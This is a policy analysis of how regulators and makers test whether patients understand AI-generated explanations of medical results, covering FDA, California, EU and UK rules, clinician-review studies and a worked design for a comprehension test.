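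In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives users personalized wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to FDA before release, according to MedTech Dive.

A tool that explains a scan report would not count as a wellness product because it deals with disease. But the wellness policy limits how clearly a product can warn its users. When a reading falls outside the range for wellness use, the product can tell the user that seeing a professional may be helpful, but it cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. "Your recent readings suggest that a check-up may be helpful" would probably be acceptable, but "Your blood pressure is abnormally high, so see a doctor this week" would not. Readers would probably understand the second message better, so a company that made its wording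 clearer after a comprehension test could bring its product under device regulation.

### Usability testing

When a company must submit a device to FDA, it may need to show that people can use it safely. FDA's human factors guidance, finalized in February 2016, covers devices whose misuse could cause serious harm. It recommends testing the finished design with at least 15 people from each group of users, and patients and nurses would usually be separate groups. Participants carry out the tasks that matter for safety in realistic conditions. Testers ask questions about what they can't easily observe, such as whether participants understood a warning.

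Human factors validation testing comes closest to a comprehension test among the evidence FDA routinely expects for devices. It is good at finding common mistakes. If 10 percent of users would misunderstand a warning, the chance that at least one of 15 participants does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent. But a test of 15 people cannot show that nearly all users understand. Even if all 15 answer a question correctly, the lower limit of the exact 95 percent confidence interval is only 78 percent. FDA's human factors guidance does not set a pass mark. Instead, the company examines each mistake and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

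Usability testing also developed around fixed controls and instructions. The maker of an AI explanation tool could show that patients can upload a report and find the answer on the screen without learning much about whether patients understand it. If 15 participants each get a different explanation, one person's mistake may come from wording that nobody else saw.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

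On August 18, 2026, FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for public comments (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft guidance nor a statement of the evidence the agency will expect. It leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

FDA proposes to rate the risk of an AI function on two scales, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One scale runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. FDA could ask for more evidence as the risk rises, but it does not specify how much each level would require. Covington notes that FDA's discussion paper also does not settle which generative AI functions are devices.

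Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that, in FDA's examples, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk and advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high risk, although the software only provides information in both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a recommendation less directive. FDA also wants testers to judge chatbots over whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end in advice.

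The FDA is considering a higher risk rating for functions that patients use. Patients usually know less medicine than clinicians and may not notice an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That justifies extra care, but the second scale still concerns incorrect outputs. It does not obviously cover the harm done when an accurate explanation of a lung nodule leads a patient to believe that the scan has ruled out cancer.

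The proposed testing has ten elements that FDA says a company might have to test, depending on the device. One is "communication and comprehension", which covers health literacy, empathy, coercive language and people's tendency to trust software too readily. Testers would also check whether the device reassures people too much, answers repeated or reworded questions consistently, and works for people with different literacy levels.

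FDA calls this stage benchmarking, and it does not involve patients. Testers run many cases through the device, and independent experts, which could include another language model, grade the output. Grading an answer for health literacy this way has the same weakness as the PEMAT checklist, because an expert can miss what an ordinary reader would misunderstand.

After benchmarking, a company might have to confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The paper describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigor:

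- running the device on past inputs from real patients
- running it alongside normal care while keeping its output hidden
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial

A comprehension test would fit best in a prospective study, because in a simulation no real patient sees the explanation, and an actor playing a patient already knows the diagnosis from the script. However, FDA would not require a prospective study in every case.

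According to RAPS, FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians qualify. The comparison makes sense for medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on medical exam questions poorly predicted how people fared when using those models. The proposal is stronger in asking companies to test the final product as patients will use it, not just the language model inside it. Hua and colleagues showed why this matters by adding a short instruction that changed three models' first replies.

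FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if companies monitor their devices closely afterward. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for AI companies, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would save money, but its point about changing models is a good one. However, the monitoring methods in the paper are repeat benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples, and automated checks for changes in the device's performance, none of which involves asking patients what they understood.

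*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies had submitted hundreds of comments by November 3. Formal policy could be months or years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance came years later.

FDA makes decisions about individual products. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model to talk with patients. According to Innolitics, fixed rules govern the medical decisions and clinicians supervise the software. FDA is also running a pilot program, TEMPO, that exempts companies from premarket authorization requirements while they collect data from actual use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

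### California's disclaimer law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and give clear instructions for reaching a person. The governor signed the law on September 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services Bill (AB 3030)*.

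The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. In an audio message, the patient must hear it at the start and the end. Administrative messages, such as those about appointments and bills, are exempt. The state authorities that license hospitals and clinics enforce the law against those facilities, and the state's medical boards enforce it against physicians.

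AB 3030 exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". A California clinic that used Art and had a doctor check every note would not need a disclaimer, but a clinic whose chatbot answered patients directly would. Patients can therefore receive AI-drafted text without being told, although most adults in Pew's June survey wanted providers to tell them.

The law does not define a review or set a minimum time for one. A careful reviewer will catch a wrong dose or a missing follow-up scan, but may well overlook a sentence that only a layperson would misread. Reviewers had approved the Bondronat summary, but readers then failed to understand its central safety warning.

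AB 3030 also does not require providers to check whether patients understand the message, the disclaimer or the instructions for reaching a person. The law does not apply when a patient pastes a report into a chatbot at home, because the chatbot's maker is not a health care provider.

### The European Union

EU law more explicitly requires devices to be understandable to ordinary people. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 26, 2021, information and instructions for lay users must be easy to understand and apply. Makers must also reduce the risk that users will misinterpret the results, as far as possible and appropriate. But the regulation does not require makers to test readers' understanding or meet a target level. Device makers commonly follow an international usability standard, IEC 62366-1, which includes a final evaluation with users but sets no pass mark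 for comprehension.

These duties apply only if the software is a device, which depends on its intended purpose, as in the US. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally falls into a risk class that requires review by a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices before sale. A tool that only stores or passes on a radiology report is not a device, but one that rewrites the report in plain words could be, depending on how far it explains what the findings mean for the patient.

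EU law requires studies with ordinary users for home tests. The maker of a home pregnancy test, for example, must submit the results of such studies to a notified body. The studies can show whether users read the line on the strip correctly. Software that explains a hospital's lab result is not a home test, although the patient also has to interpret a result alone.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This rule covers health chatbots, but knowing that a text came from AI does not help a patient understand it.

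The Act has stricter duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in medical devices that require a notified body's review. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to such devices. The 2024 text applies them from August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. One duty is to give clear and comprehensible information to "deployers", the organizations that use the system. For a tool in a patient portal, the deployer is the hospital, so a maker could comply with this duty by writing a good manual for hospital staff, without testing any of the explanations that patients receive.

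The EU medicines reform keeps the duty to consult patients about leaflets but does not extend it to a chatbot's answers about a medicine.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that counts as a medical device in the UK. Great Britain still relies on regulations from 2002 that implemented older EU directives. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations planned for 2026.

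The NHS's *How can I use generative AI tools to create patient information leaflets?*, an undated library page, suggests that staff use AI to draft a leaflet from local guidelines, adjust its reading age or translate it. Staff should then check the text against the source documents, ask subject experts to confirm the information, have fluent speakers check translations, and check readability, for which the NHS has its own tool.

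These checks would catch many errors, and the advice makes clear that the NHS organization must own the content. But it does not include having patients read the draft, even though a leaflet is a fixed text that a hospital could easily try out on ten people. The advice recommends that staff check readability as they would for any other draft, so the gap is not specific to AI. The leaflet that a drug company puts in a medicine box has to reflect consultation with patients, but a hospital may give patients its own leaflet about the same medicine without consulting any.

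### How three kinds of tools were tested

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. The company said the product was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. According to OpenAI, more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times. The company also evaluated the underlying model with HealthBench, a benchmark it had published in May 2025.

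HealthBench contains 5,000 test conversations. Physicians wrote marking criteria for each one, with up to 10 points for good features and down to −10 for bad ones. A language model is used to check which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total divided by the maximum available. For the lung nodule, hypothetical criteria might give 10 points for mentioning the follow-up scan, 5 for explaining "nodule" in plain words and 5 for inviting questions, and subtract 10 for stating that the scan rules out cancer. An answer that did only the first two would score 15 out of 20, or 75 percent.

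HealthBench is much better than a readability score because it penalizes a false all-clear and a missing key message, and some of its criteria assess how well an answer communicates. But it does not measure what a patient would believe after reading the answer. A patient could take "most spots like this are not cancer" as an all-clear, and the answer would still keep its 75 percent score.

The safeguard for Epic's Art is that a clinician reviews each draft. The message counts Memorial Hermann reported in 2026 come from the tool's use, not from a test before release. Emmie has no such clinician review, and care teams could not see its conversations at launch, so they would have had difficulty noticing misunderstandings.

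Published work on prescription instructions describes tools at an earlier stage. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (2026) describes itself as a "preclinical algorithm validation", a check of the software before use in care. Michiels (2025), in *Does AI have a place in trustworthy medicines information?*, describes a prototype from Datapharm, a UK company that publishes information about medicines. The prototype answers questions from official product information divided into small, labeled pieces. Its language model, Anthropic's Claude, retrieves only the pieces needed for the answer and shows which ones it used.

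Michiels demonstrated the prototype on a mock medicine, with questions about subjects such as use in pregnancy. He presents the prototype as an experiment. He wants its answers to be "explainable", meaning that users can trace them to an official source. A doctor or pharmacist can then check an answer's accuracy against the source, but a patient can follow the link and still misunderstand the answer. Even if the source leaflet had passed a user test, the result would not automatically apply to sentences the model wrote from it.

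The table compares the rules with the checks that makers have described for their own tools.

| Rule or tool | What must be shown, or what the maker checked | Who checks | Comprehension test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules (guidance of January 2026) | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use, unless the device is exempt or FDA is not enforcing the rules | FDA | Not in general, but FDA can ask for one |
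| FDA wellness policy (January 2026) | Nothing before sale, if the product is low risk and makes only wellness claims | The company | No |
| FDA discussion paper (August 2026) | Nothing yet | FDA is seeking views | Proposes "communication and comprehension" as a benchmarking topic |
| California's AB 3030 (since January 2025) | An AI disclaimer and a way to reach a person, or review by a licensed provider | State licensing authorities and medical boards | No |
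| EU Medical Device Regulation (since May 2021) | Information that lay users can easily understand | The maker, plus a notified body for higher-risk devices | No set test |
| EU AI Act, chatbot disclosure (since August 2026) | That people know they are dealing with AI | National authorities | No |
| NHS advice on AI leaflets (undated) | Accuracy, correct translation and readability | NHS staff | No |
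| ChatGPT Health (launched January 2026) | Physicians' feedback and HealthBench scores | OpenAI | None reported |
| Epic's Art at Memorial Hermann (2026) | A clinician's review of each note | The clinician | None reported |
| Datapharm's prototype (December 2025) | Traceable answers about a mock medicine | Datapharm | None reported |

Makers of AI explanation tools may have run comprehension tests that they have not published. 23andMe must post information about its comprehension study on a public website, but the rules in the table do not require these makers to do the same. A hospital choosing between two tools may therefore have to ask each maker whether it tested patients' understanding and what questions it used.

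## How far the older rules fit AI explanations

The older rules cover texts that a company or researcher finishes before anyone reads them. The table compares those texts with the output of an AI explanation tool.

| | European medicine leaflet | US nonprescription drug label | Consumer genetic report | Consent form | AI explanation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Fixed | Fixed | Software fills in fixed templates | Fixed | A model writes it anew each time |
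| Number of versions | One per medicine, plus translations | One per product | One per combination of results | One per trial | Potentially one per patient and question |
| Clinician between text and reader | For prescription medicines | Usually none | None | A researcher or doctor | Only if the hospital reviews drafts |
| Harm if misread | Wrong dose or missed warning | Wrong dose, wrong drug or missed emergency | False reassurance about disease risk | Joining a trial under a false impression | Missed follow-up or emergency care |
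| Pass mark | 16 of 20 readers on each question | Lower confidence limit above a preset target | 90 percent correct on each concept | None | None |
| Trigger for a new test | New active substance, new legal status or critical safety issue | New use, user group or strength, or a substantive label change | A new type of report, though FDA let 23andMe reuse its 2017 study | None | None |
| Evidence that the rule helped | Tests improved single leaflets, but no good before-and-after study exists | The naloxone test exposed a weak message about calling 911 | The 2017 study exposed a weak report, which FDA authorized anyway | Understanding did not measurably improve over 30 years | No rule to assess |

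The FDA set the most demanding comprehension targets for labels and genetic reports, which people often read without a clinician. Consent forms come with a conversation and have no target. European leaflets only partly fit this pattern. Companies must consult patients even on leaflets for prescription medicines, evidently because legislators did not think a doctor's explanation was enough.

People have used tests to find and fix faults in particular texts, but as the bottom row shows, there is much less evidence that requiring tests makes patients safer. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy one of these rules.

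### Reasons to require a test

A patient reading an AI explanation of a scan result alone at home is in much the same position as a shopper reading the label on a painkiller. But a clinician ordered the scan and remains responsible for acting on the result, whereas no clinician may know that the shopper has bought the drug. If clinicians always called about results that needed action, a misreading would usually cause a few days of needless worry or false relief. This protection is weakest for results like the lung nodule, where nothing is urgent and the patient has to come back months later. The argument for a test is therefore strongest for explanations that ask the patient to do something, and for chatbots used at home, where no clinician may know about the conversation.

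A text can also get good ratings when its readers understand it poorly, as happened with the prostate cancer texts. Hospitals could demand test results in their contracts when they buy these tools, which is a reason to oppose a legal requirement even if one accepts that ratings can mislead. But contracts would help only patients whose hospital knows what to ask for, and people using a chatbot at home have no such bargaining power.

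Makers have little reason to test unless a rule requires it. The company pays for the test, and a bad result could later help someone suing it. A good result wins few customers, because a hospital can see how much time a tool saves but not how well patients understand its explanations. Some companies test anyway. No rule required Google to run its large comprehension trial, but the trial used published passages, not patients' own results. Lawsuits could give makers another reason to test, but a patient who misread an accurate explanation would struggle to prove that the wording caused the mistake.

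Low-literacy readers bear most of the risk. They had much more trouble than other readers with the 911 step on the naloxone label, and an AI tool could likewise do well on average while failing the people who most need it. Opponents of a testing requirement can argue that these readers gain most from plain language and so lose most when a rule delays it. Ratings in the lung screening survey support that view, but test scores in the consent form trial do not. Only a test that includes enough low-literacy readers can show whether a given tool helps them. That is a reason to test, but not necessarily to hold the tool back until the test is finished.

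### Explanations that keep changing

The most basic objection to applying the older rules to AI explanations is that there is no fixed text to test. 23andMe can prepare the wording for its results in advance, but nobody can do that for every scan report and follow-up question. Testers can instead sample the explanations and estimate how often the tool misleads people. This is less useful to regulators than a leaflet test, because they cannot use it to approve any particular text.

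Makers could also lock part of the text, much as UpDoc, according to the law firm Steptoe, locks the insulin dosing in its diabetes app. A tool that explains scans could insert tested sentences for its key messages, such as "This scan cannot show whether the spot is cancer," and let the model explain the rest. But the model could contradict a tested sentence in its next reply, so testers would still have to sample whole conversations.

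A test result may also stop applying when the maker changes the model. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, compared three commercial AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. They collected most of the notes in August and the rest in June, but could not tie their results to a version because none of the products gave them a version number. Without version numbers, a hospital would not know when its comprehension test had gone out of date.

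The makers know when the language model changes, and a rule could require them to tell their customers. The rule could also spare them a full retest after each change, much as the agreed plan for 23andMe's BRCA report spares the company new FDA reviews. But a new model can alter every sentence, so a workable plan would run the same reports through the old and new versions and retest with human readers if key messages disappeared or changed.

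Such automated comparisons need a fixed marking standard. Fox and colleagues had AI reviewers check suspected errors in the scribes' notes. When they changed only the instructions to one reviewer, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 percent to 79.0 percent. A rule allowing "no more than 5 percent errors" would mean little unless it also specified how to count them.

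### The cost of waiting

Delaying a useful tool does harm, because many patients would otherwise get an unexplained report. Suppose 10,000 patients open scan reports at a hospital each month. Simplification raised comprehension by 20 percentage points in one trial and by about 2.4 points in the brain scan trial. With gains in that range, between 240 and 2,000 more patients would know the answer to a typical question. At the error rates found in simplified reports, between 90 and 400 patients would receive a serious error, which does more harm than an unanswered question. The value of releasing a tool early therefore depends on its gain in comprehension and its error rate, which a test would measure.

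The objection is strongest against a study with hundreds of readers before every release, but weak against a small user test that a maker could run during development. Opponents of a requirement also rightly argue that delaying a hospital's tool would send some patients to general chatbots, which cannot see their records. Patients already take lab results to these chatbots.

### Why tested leaflets still disappoint

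European companies have tested leaflets for two decades, yet many leaflets remain hard to read. This is partly because the law fixes most of the content, a constraint that largely doesn't apply to AI tools. The interview setting is another reason, and it would affect tests of AI explanations too. Pelizzari points out that people read more carefully when someone is watching, and that patients at home may be ill, anxious or distracted. Interview results therefore probably overestimate what patients understand at home.

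Pelizzari suggests remote testing, in which people use the material in their own surroundings. This suits a tool that patients already use on their phones, although an online test loses the interviewer's follow-up questions. Pelizzari also wants user tests of translated leaflets and accepts that the extra checks would slow approval. The same trade-off is larger for an AI tool that writes in many languages, because testing its English explanations gives little assurance that patients will understand the Spanish or Vietnamese ones.

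### Can clinician review replace a test?

Some review of AI explanations by a doctor is clearly worthwhile, though a comprehension test may seem unnecessary if a doctor reads every explanation before the patient does. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one study, about 7 percent of GPT-4's drafts for 100 invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

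Human review also helps considerably. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto to edit AI drafts or write discharge documents themselves. Blinded assessors rated the edited drafts higher than the doctors' own writing in most areas of quality, and rated the unedited drafts lowest. Only 17 doctors finished the trial, and the patients were fictional.

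Doctors answering real questions from patients leave much of the AI text alone. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered questions about cataract surgery. When they could edit AI drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been written, still rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate and less harmful than those written from scratch. The AI-assisted answers were also almost four times as long, and no patients read them.

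*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford, of which clinicians had used only 132. Error-checking software found an average of 0.27 errors in the drafts they used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians tended to reject the worse drafts. But omissions, such as failing to tell the patient to seek more urgent care or what to do if things got worse, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the used drafts. That difference is only a few cases, because the used drafts contained just 36 errors. The software also matched a physician's labels exactly on only half of 100 messages, and clinicians may have fixed some errors before sending.

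Omissions are hard to catch because, as *For the record* points out, the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. In a 2026 Stanford pilot described by epocrates, a medical reference service, missing information was the most common problem in AI-written hospital summaries. Physicians judged that 88 of 100 summaries posed no potential for harm and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. These figures are encouraging, but they reflect only the errors that the physicians noticed.

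Time pressure probably explains some of the misses. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), residents had ten minutes to read each patient's records and three minutes to edit a summary. After editing, the AI-drafted summaries contained more invented content than the physician-written ones. The residents did not know which summaries AI had drafted, so trust in the software cannot explain the difference. The AI drafts may have contained more invented content to begin with. Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest in a commentary, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, that the short review of unfamiliar patients made subtle errors harder to spot. A doctor who knows the patient should catch more of them.

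Trust can affect how closely clinicians check a draft they know comes from AI. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who regularly used AI to write clinical documents. On average, these users reported checking 70 percent of the output line by line, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. Almost two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

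*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a stricter experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, probably a much higher error rate than a hospital would accept in a real tool.

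These studies give a rough range for how many severe errors might remain after review. In the Munich trial, 40 of every 1,000 simplified scan reports had a severe factual error. If reviewers were as effective as those who corrected speech recognition, about 5 of those 40 would remain. If they caught errors only as often as the very experienced radiologists resisted a wrong suggestion, about 22 would. Checking a plain-language scan report differs from both tasks, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

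Checking also takes time, which the tools were meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer correcting an AI reply than they would have spent writing it. A hospital that expects the tools to save a lot of time therefore has a reason to accept quick approvals. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-written letters to cancer patients, acknowledges that its process assumes reviewers will catch every critical error, and that reviewers who trust the AI too much may miss some.

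Even perfect reviewers would miss some faults that a comprehension test finds, because they know too much to misread a text as a patient might. Patients did not answer questions about the clinician-approved text in any of these experiments. Review can reasonably replace an accuracy test for each document, while a comprehension test before launch shows whether lay readers understand the way the tool usually explains things.

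### General chatbots and free speech

A testing requirement limited to medical products would miss many of the explanations patients read, because OpenAI and similar companies say their chatbots are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin (2026), a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that ChatGPT Health is in practice an unregulated medical device and that FDA should act against it. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told Law360 that FDA has the authority to regulate chatbots and is choosing not to use it.

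States have begun to step in. *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* (2026), by the law firm Akin, describes Pennsylvania's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI as part of this trend. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a workgroup in May to draft recommendations and model guidelines for the boards.

Any US rule on what chatbots may tell patients would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a counselor challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy", which aims to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the ban discriminated against her talk therapy because of its viewpoint, SCOTUSblog reports. It sent the case back for a lower court to apply strict scrutiny, which a law passes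 only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the Chiles decision will affect other laws on medical practice. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that the decision extends directly to AI. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends chatbot output in general as protected speech, even when it is disturbing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a more measured view, weighing free speech against the states' power to protect health. It says it is hard to tell where regulation of medical conduct ends and interference with speech begins.

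Unlike Colorado's ban, a comprehension test would not favor one side of a dispute. According to CAFE, Justice Kagan suggested in a separate opinion that *Chiles* might have been decided differently if the law had been viewpoint-neutral. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots have much weaker protection than social media because they respond to individual users instead of hosting public debate. Thayer writes about child safety measures, such as age verification, and does not discuss comprehension tests.

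Neutrality would be hard to maintain in practice because someone has to decide which answers count as correct, and for a disputed treatment that decision could look like an official viewpoint. A ban on release until a chatbot passes would probably face more legal trouble than a duty to publish results, because US courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance. The neutrality problem is smallest for tools inside patient portals, where key messages come from the patient's own report and a regulator could judge the tool by whether readers understood what the radiologist had written.

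### Options between all and nothing

Regulators could require comprehension tests only for high-risk uses, such as explanations of cancer findings, medicine doses or symptoms that may need emergency care. FDA's August discussion paper also calls for more evidence as risk rises, but it does not reserve reader tests for the higher levels. According to AGG's *Paranoid Android*, FDA's digital health advisers have discussed what evidence to require for AI mental health tools. Neither the paper nor the advisers have proposed exactly this option for comprehension tests. The main difficulty with it is that a conversation can move from a low-risk question to a high-risk one, so makers would have to test any chatbot that cannot reliably hand over high-risk questions to a person.

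Another option is to test each system once instead of testing each text. The precedent is 23andMe's reuse of its 2017 study, which passed overall even though one report did poorly. A better version would require the system to pass for each broad type of explanation, such as scans, lab results and medicines. FDA's idea of testing the whole device for "communication and comprehension" comes close, but experts or another model would do the grading. None of the regulators, companies or researchers named so far has proposed a single reader test for each system.

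A lighter test before release could be combined with sampling afterward. Innolitics wants companies to be able to rely more on monitoring, and Subramanian and Rosner say hospitals will need to keep checking AI quality after launch. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* suggests using clinicians' edits as evidence, but warns that few edits can mean either accurate drafts or careless reviewers. None of these sources proposes asking patients what they understood. A portal could ask a small share of patients one question after they read an explanation, and show the correct answer to anyone who got it wrong. This would test real patients' understanding, although those who choose to answer may be better readers than those who don't.

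The least intrusive option is to publish comprehension results without a pass mark and let hospitals decide. FDA already makes 23andMe post information about its study, though it also sets a 90 percent target. The closest voluntary version is the AI Care Standard, described in TechTarget's *Standard for AI-based patient communication launches*. The PatientAI Collaborative, which includes leaders from Stanford Medicine and the hospital company HCA Healthcare, developed it for AI that communicates with patients or shapes what clinicians send them. It includes questions for hospitals to ask about a tool and ten principles, one of which is that AI should empower patients to understand their health. TechTarget does not mention a test on readers. The AI Care Standard's *Evaluation Framework* describes its examples of good practice as "not scores or prescriptions".

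Tilton, Caplan and Cole propose RECAP, a framework for AI health education that includes clarity among its five criteria, but a reviewer could judge clarity without asking any patients. A hospital could add a comprehension question to either framework immediately, but to compare two tools it would need results from similar readers answering equally hard questions. Even a rule that only required disclosure of results, with no pass mark, would therefore have to standardize the test.

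## A worked design for testing an AI explanation tool

Suppose a company has built a tool that explains blood results. When a patient opens a result in the portal, the tool writes an explanation of about 150 words, and no clinician reads it first. The company wants to show that patients understand these explanations, and hospitals want a figure they can use to compare the tool with its competitors.

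The closest published study of a real tool, *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026), measured usability but did not test understanding. In it, 131 patients in San Diego tried an AI assistant in a trial copy of MyChart, using their own test results. They gave it an average usability score of 81 out of 100, and 77 percent were very or extremely likely to use it again. The researchers did not log the assistant's answers or review them systematically. When one patient with colon polyps asked how worried to be, the researchers commented that the polyp's harmless tissue type was reassuring but its size still called for follow-up. A comprehension test would cover this kind of key message.

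### Key messages, misreadings and targets

The company first sorts results by how soon the patient must act. Clinicians then write down what readers must understand and which mistakes could hurt them. The values and targets in this table are invented.

| Severity | Example | Key message | Dangerous misreading | Target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Potassium of 6.4, far above the range | Get medical care today | "I'll eat fewer bananas and wait" | 90 |
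| Needs follow-up | HbA1c of 8.4 percent | See your clinician within weeks, and don't change your medicine before then | "That's normal" | 90 |
| Nearly normal | Platelets just below the range | Mention it at your next visit | "I should go to the emergency department" | 80 |

HbA1c shows average blood sugar over the past few months. According to the review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, only 51 percent of 1,817 adults recognized a value of 8.4 percent as out of range. Overreacting to a result also does harm. *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results* warns that patients may go to the hospital over a value that a routine visit could handle. Including nearly normal results in the test also identifies readers who answer "call the doctor at once" regardless of the text.

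Some wrong answers are worse than others. A reader who isn't sure what a potassium result means is fairly safe if they would phone the clinic that day, but not if they plan to wait. The company should therefore also limit the share of dangerous misreadings, for example to 5 percent for urgent results.

### Results, texts and readers

A hospital supplies past results with the names removed. The company draws 60 at random from each severity group, with quotas for common types of test. Without these groups, a random draw would contain very few urgent results.

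The tool then explains all 180 results using the same model version, instructions and filters it will use for patients. The company keeps the first explanation of each result, even if it is bad, and shows it in the portal's real layout.

Six hundred people each read three explanations in random order, one from each severity group, and each text has ten readers. Four of the ten have low literacy and two speak English as a second language, and some may be in both groups. *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients’ Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results* (Zikmund-Fisher, Exe and Witteman, 2014) found that skill with numbers and skill with words each matter, so the screening test should cover both.

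Another 300 people see only the laboratory's original table for the same results, with five readers per result. FDA describes its label studies as uncontrolled, meaning they have no such comparison group. The comparison is useful here because patients will see the table whether or not the hospital buys the tool. If 60 percent understand the table and 88 percent understand the explanation, the tool misses its 90 percent target but still helps many people. If 92 percent understand the table, the tool adds little.

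Interviewers read out open questions, such as "What would you do after seeing this result, and when?", while the reader can still look at the text. The FDA notes that a trained interviewer makes people with low literacy less likely to fail because they misread the question. Interviewers can lead people toward an answer, so they need a script. Two markers, who don't know which version the reader saw, then compare each answer with a key that clinicians wrote from the laboratory result, not from the AI text.

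### Why readers and texts must both be sampled

If 600 people read one explanation, the company learns a great deal about that explanation but almost nothing about the next one. Having ten people read the same text also provides less evidence about the tool than having each person read a different text, because an unclear sentence in a shared text will mislead several readers.

Researchers in education face the same problem when they test a teaching method on whole classes, since students in one class share a teacher. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, give the usual correction, called the design effect:

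design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the number of readers per text and ρ (rho) is the correlation between readers of the same text. The correlation is 0 when it makes no difference which text people read, and 1 when the readers of each text are either all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of readers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent readers.

The calculations below use an assumed ρ of 0.1. According to Dreyhaupt and colleagues, most correlations of this kind lie between 0 and 0.20. If 94 percent of answers are correct overall, a ρ of 0.1 means that scores for individual texts have a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points.

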